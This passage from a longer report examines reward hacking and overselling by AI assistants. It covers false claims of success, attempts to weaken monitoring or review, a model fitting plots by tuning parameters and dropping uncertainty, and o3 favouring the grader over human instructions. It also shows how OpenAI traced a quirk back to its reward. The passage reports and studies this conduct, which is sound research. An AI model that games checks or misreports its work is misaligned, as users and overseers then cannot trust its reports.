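Greenblatt acknowledges that lack of skill could explain some of this behaviour. A model may fail to notice a flaw, or misjudge how much of a task remains. It often admits the problem when asked, which suggests that it could have reported it without being asked. But Greenblatt also found that asking a model to look for issues sometimes led it to assume that one existed. A fair test would be to ask the same question about finished and unfinished work and compare how often the model reports a fault in each.

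Greenblatt's evidence comes from his own use, which he describes as unusual because he often gives models very hard tasks and lets them run for a long time unsupervised. Anthropic has since released newer models. He estimated a roughly 70 per cent chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks as demanding, relative to the models' abilities, as his were. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is almost as hard as doing the work.

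An employee of an AI laboratory, who sometimes describes current models as fairly well aligned, praised the report and did not contest its specific claims. But the employee objected that it left out the worse behaviour that researchers had feared and that current models do not show. In the employee's view, these models do not scheme against their developers, pursue harmful goals across many situations or take strategic steps to hide mistakes, and they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that they generally admit mistakes but was less sure that none deliberately try to please the grader in training. The two positions are compatible, because training could reward misleading reports without producing a model that plans to deceive anyone.

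Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, described a similar experience when he used Claude to write a paper. The model adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of finding the errors. For one plot, it dropped a source of uncertainty as too large, then smoothed the curve. Schwartz caught this because he knew how the calculation should go, but a less expert user would probably have accepted the plot.

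*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises a broader study of real coding sessions that the research organisation Transluce published in August 2026. Transluce looked for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. It found high rates of both, and judged nearly 2 per cent of the sessions to be flagrant or highly consequential. At that rate, a programmer with ten sessions a week would meet a severe case about every five weeks. Much code is easy to test, but in these sessions no automatic grader checked the model's summary of its own work.

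Developers' own reports can give a more favourable picture. Greenblatt quotes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, which calls it the company's best aligned so far "on essentially every dimension we can measure". The restriction to what Anthropic can measure matters for hard-to-grade work, where a convincing but incomplete report could pass whatever measure the developer uses. Greenblatt doubts that a fixed set of tests can compare models fairly, because he sees most of the problems on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and that limit moves with each release. He had not used Mythos Preview but guessed that it was somewhat but not hugely better than its predecessors.

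### Tracing a habit to its reward

Observing a behaviour in a deployed assistant rarely reveals its cause. Flattery and exaggerated progress reports could come from reinforcement learning, but models also learn from example answers before that stage, and from human text, which contains plenty of both. Usually only the developer has the records needed to separate these influences.

OpenAI traced one habit of its models, increasingly mentioning goblins and gremlins, to a reward (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1. A "Nerdy" personality that users could choose produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as others.

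The Nerdy personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could have explained the creature words without any fault in the reward. To check this, OpenAI compared outputs from training that answered the same task with and without those words. The Nerdy reward favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. The reward applied only to answers given under the Nerdy instructions, but during training the mentions rose by almost the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI also found many creature words in the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and thinks that reusing model-written text helped to spread them.

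This is better evidence of a cause than OpenAI published for the GPT-4o update, because it includes a direct check of what the reward favoured. It still doesn't include a matching training run without that reward. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, so a later decline in those words would not show how much each change contributed.

Rogero summarises an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that compared versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in training. The experiment gave the model different beliefs about what users, developers and the grader preferred. When human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences, the model favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. This links the tendency to training but not to any particular reward.

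Overselling is much harder to trace than mentions of goblins, because a word search can't find it. A developer could write two reports on the same unfinished project, one candid and one that implies success, and score both with the rewards used in training. If the misleading report scored higher across many projects, the reward would be a likely cause. If the candid one scored higher, the developer would have to look elsewhere, such as in the text and example answers the model learned from. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have access to the rewards.
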